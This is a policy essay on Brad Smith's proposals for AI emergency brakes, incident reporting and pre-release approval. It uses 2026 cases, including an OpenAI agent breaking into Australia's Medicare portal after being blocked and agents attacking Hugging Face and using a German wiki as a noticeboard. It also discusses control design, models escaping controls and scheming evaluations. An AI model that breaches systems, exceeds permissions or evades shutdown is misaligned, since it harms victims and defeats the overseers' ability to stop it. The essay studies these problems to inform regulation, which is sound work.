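Smith's comparison is most accurate about measurement. An inspector can count the bacteria in milk to find out whether it is safe enough to sell, and an engineer can measure whether a washing machine overheats. Nobody had an equivalent test for whether an AI agent would stay within its permissions, and the numbers in China's standard do not measure this. A law can require a developer to "assess and reduce" risks, but without an agreed limit the developer and the regulator may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. California trusts the company more, a bit like letting a dairy choose its own bacterial limit and fining it only for exceeding that limit.

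He was also right that almost no government outside China required developers to get its approval before releasing a frontier model. But the washing machine is a poor example here, because it does not need government approval either.

As a statement about the number of rules, the comparison was wrong for the EU, where frontier developers had duties on testing, documentation, security and incidents, and faced possible fines far above those for a faulty washing machine. It was also an overstatement for California, and was closest to the truth in Britain, where Smith made it, and in US federal law. Microsoft had signed the EU's code of practice, so Smith presumably knew about the EU rules. Saying that AI did not have enough safety rules would have been more accurate than saying it had fewer than a washing machine.

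The comparisons with washing machines and milk also support different policies. The washing machine comparison supports technical standards, a duty to report defects and a power to recall products. The milk comparison supports licensing producers and inspecting them regularly, which is closer to the licences Microsoft proposed in 2023 than to the evaluation of each new model that Smith called most important in 2026.

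## The first proposal: an emergency brake

Of Smith's three proposals, the emergency brake is the most like an ordinary product rule, because it would require companies to build a specific feature into what they sell. It would apply to any AI system that controls autonomous devices, such as driverless cars, or critical infrastructure, such as the electricity and water supply. According to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026), Smith wanted the companies that run the models to hold the brake, and wanted it in the underlying cloud infrastructure too.

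It isn't clear how far beyond devices and infrastructure Smith meant the brake to apply. NDTV's *Act With Urgency* quotes him as wanting it "especially" for AI on critical infrastructure "or some other kind of automated system". A law that followed the narrower wording would not have covered the best-known incident of the summer, the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents involved controlled neither devices nor infrastructure.

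The brake is separate from the government power that Smith described to ITV and likened to grounding aircraft. A law would need to provide for both, because a company with a working brake could refuse to use it, and a company without one might be unable to carry out a government's shutdown order quickly.

### The 2023 version

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint introduced the brake with a story about lifts. The public distrusted them until 1854, when the inventor Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own machine above a crowd in New York and the brake caught it. Microsoft wanted governments to secure something similar for AI in four steps:

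1. The government defines which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. A customer service agent at an electricity company would not count.
2. Developers build the brake in from the start. The system must be able to disengage or switch off if it behaves in a way nobody intended.
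3. Operators test and monitor the system regularly. They test it in the setting where they will use it, because a model that works well in one product may fail in another.
4. Operators run these systems only in licensed data centres. To get the licence, a data centre must give people a second, separate way to step in if the first one fails.

The blueprint is inconsistent about who is responsible for the second step. Smith's foreword gives the duty to operators, but the detailed section gives it to developers. A water company that buys its software cannot easily redesign it, while the software's developer may not know how the pumps are connected. A law would probably have to divide the duty between operators and developers.

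### What changed by 2026

Smith raised the idea again in early 2024, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft president compares artificial intelligence to Terminator* (2024). He compared it to the emergency brakes on buses and trains, and to films like *Terminator* in which people win by turning the machine off.

The 2026 version gives a bigger role to the company that runs the model, which makes sense because so many businesses now use models over the internet and don't control the computers they run on. The government's power to order a shutdown is also new. In 2023 Microsoft wanted governments to define the systems covered, make operators test them and license the data centres, but its section on brakes did not give governments the power to stop a system in an emergency.

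Nadella's post, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), added that the controls on what a model can access and do "must sit outside the model". He traced this design principle to a 1970s rule of information security that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

A person can stop an agent in two ways. The first is to send the model an instruction to stop, which works only if the model reads and follows it. The second is to have the ordinary software between the model and its tools block any further commands, which works even if the model is faulty or an attacker has taken it over. A brake must not depend on the model's cooperation, so only the second way is good enough. Microsoft's draft Code of Conduct, which tells models to respect a shutdown, is a useful addition to that software but can't replace it.

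### An example: the pumps at a water utility

Suppose a water utility uses an AI agent to schedule the pumps that fill a town's storage tank. The agent looks at expected demand and electricity prices and does most of the pumping at night, when power is cheap. It runs on a frontier model that the utility reaches over the internet, and the model's developer runs the model on computers rented from a cloud provider.

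One evening, after an update to the model, the agent starts leaving the pumps off when they should be on. The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres and the town uses 500 an hour, so a full tank would last 12 hours. If an alarm sounds when the tank is half full, the staff have six hours before it runs dry.

The control room staff will probably notice first, if the tank's sensor sends its readings directly to them. If they relied on the agent's own reports, a faulty agent might tell them that everything was fine. The shift supervisor then cuts the agent's access to the pumps. The agent can still write schedules, but they no longer have any effect.

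| Level | Who notices | Who may act | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Control room staff | Shift supervisor | The agent's access to the pumps | The pumps, under simpler controls |
| Model developer | Its own monitoring staff, or customers who complain | Engineer on duty | The updated model, or its use of tools | An earlier version of the model |
| Cloud provider | Its security team, or the developer | Authorised staff | The computers running the model | The provider's other services |
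| Government | A regulator that hears from several utilities | The official named in the law | The model's use in water systems, or the whole model | Each utility's own backup |

The utility's brake is the fastest and disrupts the fewest people. The others are useful when the fault is not local. If 40 utilities received the same update, the developer could return all of them to the earlier version at once, instead of waiting for 40 supervisors to notice. The cloud provider's brake is for when the developer can't or won't act, and a government order is for problems the companies have failed to deal with.

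To keep the water running, the utility also needs a backup that works without AI, such as a simple controller that starts a pump when the tank falls to a set level and stops it when the tank is full. The electricity would cost more, but the taps would work. Staff need to practise running the pumps by hand, or they may forget how.

The changeover also needs care. The agent may have closed one valve and not yet opened another, so the backup has to put the equipment into a known safe state. A brake that cut the power to everything could do more damage than the bad schedule, because stopping large pumps suddenly can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst them.

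### What the law required, and what Congress was considering

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to Smith's proposal. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027.

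Even then, they might not cover the pump agent. Software that monitors water pressure for safety reasons is clearly a safety component, but the utility could argue that its agent only saves money on electricity. A regulator could reply that people's health is at risk if the agent fails.

American law offered less precedent for an emergency brake. A 2018 federal law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their automated systems and write an emergency plan, but it does not mention AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy and to consider guidance such as the NIST framework. That framework recommends a means of deactivating AI systems, but the act does not require one.

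The most detailed plan for giving the government power to shut down AI systems was a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable single functions or shut the model down.

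The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious loss of control, or after unintended AI conduct had caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out on its own servers, and officials would have no direct access to them. The company would also have to keep the model's weights and records for investigators. Fines would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

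A bad pump schedule in one town would fall far below the damage threshold. Officials could still act if an AI system in critical infrastructure ignored instructions, but for most faults the utility would have to rely on its own emergency brake.

Members of Congress introduced two more bills on controlling AI in September. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act. None of these bills had become law when Smith spoke.

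### Open-weight models on private machines

A developer cannot switch off an open-weight model that somebody has downloaded. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and many kinds of network. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she said. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help much with downloaded models, since it covers only companies that run a large commercial system themselves.

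Nadella's principle is a good reply in the water utility's case. He applied it to both closed and open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). If the supervisor can cut the agent's access to the pumps, it doesn't matter who developed the model or where it runs. Microsoft's 2023 rule on licensed data centres would add a second brake, because the utility could not legally run the pumps from an unlicensed computer.

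The reply does not hold when an attacker runs an open-weight model at home and uses it to break into the utility. No honest operator is there to pull the brake, so the utility has to rely on its ordinary security.

### Stopping a service that people depend on

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in the same article that a shutdown could disrupt businesses overnight if officials ordered it too readily or without clear standards. Small companies would probably suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

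Smith's comparison with aircraft is helpful, but it only partly supports his case. When a regulator grounds a type of aircraft, the order stops further flights but lets those already in the air land normally. An agent that is running pumps is more like an aircraft in the air, so the sensible equivalent is to refuse new tasks and bring the current ones to a safe end. The AI Kill Switch Act allows for this with its gradual steps, and developers might also have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

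Even an orderly halt is disruptive. In November 2026, network problems forced the United States to ground flights, and officials saw no evidence that AI was the cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). A hospital that had built its work around one AI model might not be able to wait out a halt the way those passengers could wait for a later flight.

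### Mistaken and political shutdowns

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act at least partly answers each of these questions, but Smith has said much less about them publicly.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to use such a power wrongly than to stop an intrusion with it. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 somewhat supports his view. But the US government forced that withdrawal without a dedicated shutdown law, so refusing to pass one would not prevent political shutdowns. A law could make such shutdowns harder by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting a court review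 the order within days and making the order expire unless renewed.

Thierer also feared a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and do no more. Some may, but the minimum would still improve safety at companies that now do less. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security made roughly this argument to ITPro, adding that a brake would not make AI secure by itself.

The harm from a mistaken shutdown depends on who orders it. If the supervisor cuts off the agent because of a broken sensor, the utility pays a bit more for electricity that night. If a government shuts down a model by mistake, every customer loses it. The utility's brake should therefore be easy to use, while a national order should require much stronger evidence.

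### Authority across borders

Suppose the utility is in England, the developer in California and the computers in Ireland. The British government could order the utility to disconnect the agent, but it would have trouble enforcing an order against the developer or the data centre. The US government could order the developer to shut down the model everywhere, and the English utility would lose it without anyone in Britain having a say.

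Aviation has dealt with a similar problem without a world regulator. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, Britain and the EU followed a day later, and the United States, where Boeing makes it, came last. Each authority needed power only over its own airspace. Governments could do the same with AI by ordering operators in their own countries to disconnect a model. This would protect their pumps and power stations, but not from a rogue agent attacking over the internet from abroad. To stop that agent, they would need help from the country where it runs, and Smith has not explained how a government could require it.

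## The second proposal: incident reports and telling the victims

Smith's second proposal includes two duties for when an AI agent breaks into somebody's system: reporting the incident to an authority and telling the victim. An authority that collects reports from many developers can spot recurring faults, and it can wait a few days for an accurate account. The victim has to close the security hole and find out what the agent took, so they need a warning right away, even if it is incomplete. In October 2026, AI laws in the EU and California required developers to report some incidents to an authority but did not require them to tell the victim.

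### The data breach model

Smith borrowed the idea from data breach law. The best-known example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has separate tests for when a breach must be reported and when the victims must be told.

Under Article 33, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. It doesn't have to if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If it doesn't have all the facts in time, it can send the rest later.

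Under Article 34, it must also tell the people whose data was breached "without undue delay", but only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A clinic that loses readable medical records has to tell both the authority and its patients, but if the records were on a properly encrypted laptop, it may not have to tell anybody.

Data breach law is an imperfect model because it requires the organisation that was broken into to report, not the intruder. Smith wants to put the duty on the company whose agent broke in. The GDPR also covers only personal data. A legislator could copy the deadline and the two tests, but would have to write the rest of the rule from scratch.

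### What developers already had to report

The table sets out the legal texts as they stood in October 2026, along with the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
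| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Death or injury after a loss of control or a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
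| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |

The EU's code comes closest to requiring developers to notify victims. A developer's report to the AI Office has to describe the harm and the victim or affected group, but neither the code nor the three laws require the developer to tell those harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they decide for themselves whether to tell a victim, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law.

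California's threshold is high. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if it involves at least 50 deaths, losses above $1 billion, or a chemical or biological weapon. If an agent searched through a hospital's servers for a month and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

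### The Medicare breach

The clearest test of these rules comes from Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the case, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled a timeline in eastern Australian time:

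- **19 June, between 4 and 5 am:** OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in. (In California it was still 18 June, which probably explains why some reports give that date.)
- **12 August at the latest:** OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
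- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the e-mail in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the vulnerability was real.
- **About 19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it.
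- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public.

The e-mail came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for the remaining 29 without telling Services Australia. The public found out two weeks after the e-mail.

The damage was small. According to OpenAI's e-mail, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of some internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data. Albanese objected partly to how the agent behaved. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer"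 when the portal blocked it.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, because a false alarm wastes the victim's time. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability five days after the e-mail arrived, with a weekend in between, and OpenAI had its own agent's records to work from. It could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, as the GDPR allows. Until the agency fixed the vulnerability, anyone else who found it could have exploited it.

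The next table applies each deadline as if the law had covered the case, with the clock starting on 12 August.

| Rule | Last day to report | Days late on 10 September | Would it really have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | No. The agent apparently took no personal data, and the duty would have been on Services Australia |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | No. It was not in force, and nobody died or got hurt |
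| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 | Perhaps, if the breach was "serious" and the code covers an internal agent |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Almost certainly not, since nobody died or got hurt |

The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days, but 29 days would be hard to defend as "without undue delay". It is disputed whether the Act covers a model in testing. MLex (2026) notes that the exemption for testing does not extend to tests in the real world. Sending an agent to look things up on live websites, as OpenAI did, seems closer to a real-world test than the case of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had meant to contain those agents.

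None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty alongside it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

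The e-mail was slow to reach the victim, and nobody sent a separate report to the officials who deal with national cybersecurity. They depended on Services Australia to pass the news on, which took nine days. Marles had met Sam Altman in California in early September, about a week before the e-mail.

A deadline also doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia has its own duty to report data breaches to the privacy regulator, but it has often been slower than OpenAI was. Auditors found that it sent 117 of 165 notices at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

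In November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended), and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027 but has not fixed the reporting deadline. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggested in September that it might be 72 hours, as in other Australian rules. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

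### What counts as an incident

Developers will read a vague definition narrowly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, but it filed no report after independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm that, and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be before a developer must report it.

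A second case is harder to classify. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI knew but did not tell the public, because it thought the activity fell short of a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI told the EU. ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming that an incident report had arrived, but Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Regnier's statement seems the better evidence because he is a named official, unless he meant the earlier report about Hugging Face.

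The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that the Act covered the Hugging Face attack but may not cover future incidents.

One answer is to use a different trigger for each duty. Developers could be required to notify victims of any unauthorised access, whether or not it did harm. A developer can usually tell from its records whether an agent got into a system without permission, and the victim is better placed to judge the damage. Reports to an authority could still depend on how serious the incident was, but with a lower threshold than California's. Governor Gavin Newsom moved in this direction in September, when he told state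 agencies to recommend how to extend SB 53's reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

### Near misses

The best evidence for collecting reports of near misses comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

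The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes information others can learn from. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty. That protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

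OpenAI had a comparable warning in 2026. Its staff saw agents going online without permission in late May, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told other developers, Anthropic and Meta might have looked for the same behaviour sooner.

Since then OpenAI has begun to publish such cases under a voluntary scheme, announced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no timetable, and Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains that these include cases that may require telling a third party. The scheme is therefore weakest when there is a victim to inform, as there was in the Medicare breach, which would probably have counted as complex.

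Companies will report more freely if the report cannot be used to punish them. Australia has already tried this for ransomware, where criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Its Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) limits what officials may do with a company's report of a ransom payment and the use of that report as evidence against the company. The government also expects to give AI companies some protection if they report on time. But the aviation scheme mostly protects individual pilots, who risk their own lives when they fly badly. A large company faces no such danger and might see prompt reporting as an easy way to escape a fine. It would be sensible to give full protection to reports of near misses but only partial protection to reports of real harm.

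### Who reports when several companies are involved

In the Medicare case, OpenAI both developed the model and operated the agent, but often these will be different companies. Suppose a travel agency uses an agent that runs on one company's model and on computers rented from another, and the agent breaks into a hotel's booking system. The travel agency knows what it asked the agent to do. The developer may be able to see whether the same fault has appeared for other customers, and the cloud provider may notice only some odd traffic. If the law requires only that "the company" report the incident, each may wait for the others to do it.

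Under the GDPR, a firm that merely processes data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and the client then tells the authority and the individuals affected. The AI Act has a similar chain of reports for high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed it. A business that uses such a system and discovers a serious incident must immediately inform its supplier.

For rogue agents, a law could require the cloud provider and the developer to warn the travel agency, which would tell the hotel. The developer would report to the authority, since the developer is the one that can correct the model. If the travel agency didn't tell the hotel within a day or so, the developer would have to. Smith spoke of AI providers in general. Microsoft can be the developer, the cloud provider or the seller of the agent, so it has a direct interest in how a law divides these duties.

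### Secrecy while a flaw is open

An incident report may describe exactly how to break into the victim's system. If an authority publishes it too early, criminals can quickly use it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said AI had cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours.

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure for this. They tell the software's owner privately, allow a fixed period for repairs (Google's Project Zero team normally gives 90 days) and then publish. The same order would work for AI incidents. The victim would be told at once, the authority in confidence, and the public after the repair or by a fixed date, whichever comes first. The fixed date matters because both the developer and an embarrassed victim may prefer silence. In September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI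 would announce the breach before they were ready.

California exempts its incident reports from public records requests and plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. This does enough to keep unfixed flaws secret, but yearly summaries are far too slow to warn other developers.

### Too many reports

If the penalty for not reporting is high and the definition of an incident is vague, companies will report more than they need to. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC (2025), found that 211 of the data breach notices it received in 2024, or 18.6%, were not required. Those notices are a nuisance, but about four in five of the notices it received were required. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the GDPR's rule so that organisations would report only high-risk breaches and would have 96 hours to do so.

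AI could produce far more reports than data breaches do, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The EU already has partial remedies for excess reporting. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a developer can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes provisions meant to stop one event from triggering overlapping reports under different laws. Near misses could be reported in a monthly batch, which would leave the urgent channel free for break-ins.

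For now, too few reports seem to be the bigger problem. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. California's attorney general says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The two figures may use different definitions, but the second came out only because an official with legal powers had asked.

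### Liability for negligence

On ITV, Smith also said that negligent developers should be liable when someone misuses their AI to cause a catastrophe. SMARTmania reports the remark without further detail, so the discussion below describes ordinary negligence law in England and the United States, which differs in some respects between the two countries.

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family sues the developer. It would have to prove four things:

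1. **The developer owed the patient a duty of care.** Courts are reluctant to make one person answer for another's deliberate crime, but they make exceptions. In 1970 Britain's highest court held that the Home Office could be liable after young offenders escaped from their supervisors on an island and damaged a yacht. The supervisors had control of them, and the damage was a likely result of an escape. The comparison suits a rogue agent rather better than a customer who misuses a model.
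2. **The developer failed to take reasonable care.** American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If better monitoring costs $1 million a year and would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, it prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a developer that goes without it looks negligent. In practice nobody knows the probability, so the two sides' experts would argue about industry standards instead.
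3. **The failure caused the death.** If the gang could have done the same with an open-weight model, the family may lose at this point.
4. **The harm was foreseeable and of a kind the law compensates.** Death and injury are. Purely financial losses often are not, which could leave the hospital's other customers and suppliers with nothing.

The evidence for the second and third points is mostly in the developer's own records. A victim who isn't notified may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it.

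California chose a different route on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable". Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges a public nuisance, and asks for civil penalties and changes to OpenAI's practices. The state can therefore challenge unsafe testing without first finding a victim who can prove a loss. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does little to rebut Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

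Australia is considering a criminal offence for developers whose models cause harm that the developers had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to UA.News, which summarises a report in The Guardian.

Smith's version is fairly mild. He did not ask for the rule that American law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which makes the people who carry them out liable for damage even if they were careful. By limiting his proposal to catastrophic damage, he also left out every incident publicly known by October 2026, including the Medicare breach. If a catastrophe cost more than the developer is worth, victims could win in court and still not get full compensation. Many countries make the operators of nuclear power stations carry insurance or other financial cover for this reason, and a law on frontier models could require the same of developers.

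Liability also discourages incident reporting. Each report a developer files makes the next similar accident more foreseeable, which makes it easier to argue that the developer was negligent. A careful company therefore has good reason to fix the fault, but its lawyers also have good reason to advise against writing the report. A legal duty to report would remove that choice.

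## The third proposal: government approval before release

Smith called government evaluation before release the most important of his three proposals, but news reports differ on what he wanted it to require. According to some, he wanted governments to test the most capable models, while others reported that he wanted a model kept off the market until a government approved it.

### What Smith asked for

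The mildest version of this proposal comes from Smith's briefing in Dublin, where, according to NDTV, he asked for stronger testing and evaluation before release. Leong (2026) reports in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* that Smith urged governments to require inspection by outside evaluators.

The summary at the top of Constantin's article says Smith wants government sign-off, but the text presents the measure as a question of whether evaluators should sign off. SMARTmania also presents it as a question.

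Smith's words fit the more tentative version. He told the BBC that governments know how to inspect and certify other products and should "think about how to apply it to AI". He probably wanted evaluation to be compulsory but had not decided whether the evaluators should be able to block a release. However, his examples of milk and passenger aircraft suggest that he favoured approval.

Smith was much plainer in June 2023, when Microsoft was promoting its licensing scheme. He told a London technology conference that a powerful model "probably should get a licence" and that somebody would have to be in a position to grant it (City AM, *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*). By September 2026 he was telling Bloomberg only that Microsoft backed the use of independent evaluators (*Microsoft President Backs Deployment of AI Safety Evaluators*, 2026).

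Approval is the harder version to design. Aviation, Smith's own example, shows how much work it involves.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft in seven phases, which the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets out. In outline, they work like this:

1. The manufacturer presents its design, and the FAA fixes the rules that the design must meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
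2. The two sides agree how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule, including the tests it will run and what counts as a pass.
3. The manufacturer builds and tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flight tests.
4. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
5. The FAA audits the factory and issues a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design.

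The EU's system is similar, according to *Aircraft certification*, a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Authorities also check and accept each other's certificates under bilateral agreements, so a manufacturer does not have to start again in every country.

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* gives the approval standard for dangerous faults. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single fault may be able to cause it. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours.

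Engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by combining the rough failure rates of its parts, rather than by testing it for a billion hours. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method does not work well for complex software, which can get into more states than anyone can test. The FAA therefore also accepts evidence about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software.

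Certification can still miss a fatal fault. The FAA spent about five years certifying the Boeing 737 MAX, and its experts tested the automatic flight control software that later contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency tested the redesigned software, audited how Boeing had developed it, tried it with crews from four airlines and set new training requirements before the aircraft could return to service. An approval regime for AI would need the same power to withdraw an approval and set the conditions for restoring it.

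### What approval of a frontier model would require

If a developer applied to release a model that can work as an agent for a whole day without help, the authority would have to settle several questions that aviation regulators have had decades to work out.

The law must specify which models need approval. As Microsoft admitted in 2023, a threshold based on computing power misses capable models trained with less. A threshold based on abilities would catch those, but someone would have to test each model to learn whether it needs approval. The two can be combined so that a computing threshold triggers a short screening test and only models with worrying abilities go on to a full review.

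The authority must then decide what to measure. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models for problems such as self-preservation, helping people with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* describes. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for these tests. An authority would want to test a model without those safeguards to learn what a thief who stole the weights could do, and also with them to learn what an ordinary customer could do.

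The pass mark is probably the hardest part. If the evaluators give the agent 10,000 tasks and it never breaks into anything, they can be 95% confident that the true break-in rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 break-ins a day. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, the evaluators would need about 30 million tasks without a break-in. They also can't calculate the rate from the known failure rates of independent parts, as engineers do, because nobody can divide a model into such parts.

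Whether a model passes could also depend on which tests an authority chooses. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did especially well on some tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, and especially badly on others.

Some dangerous results, such as Mythos's skill at finding software flaws, are not faults. An authority should therefore be able to grant limited approval, such as for vetted security teams only, and widen it later.

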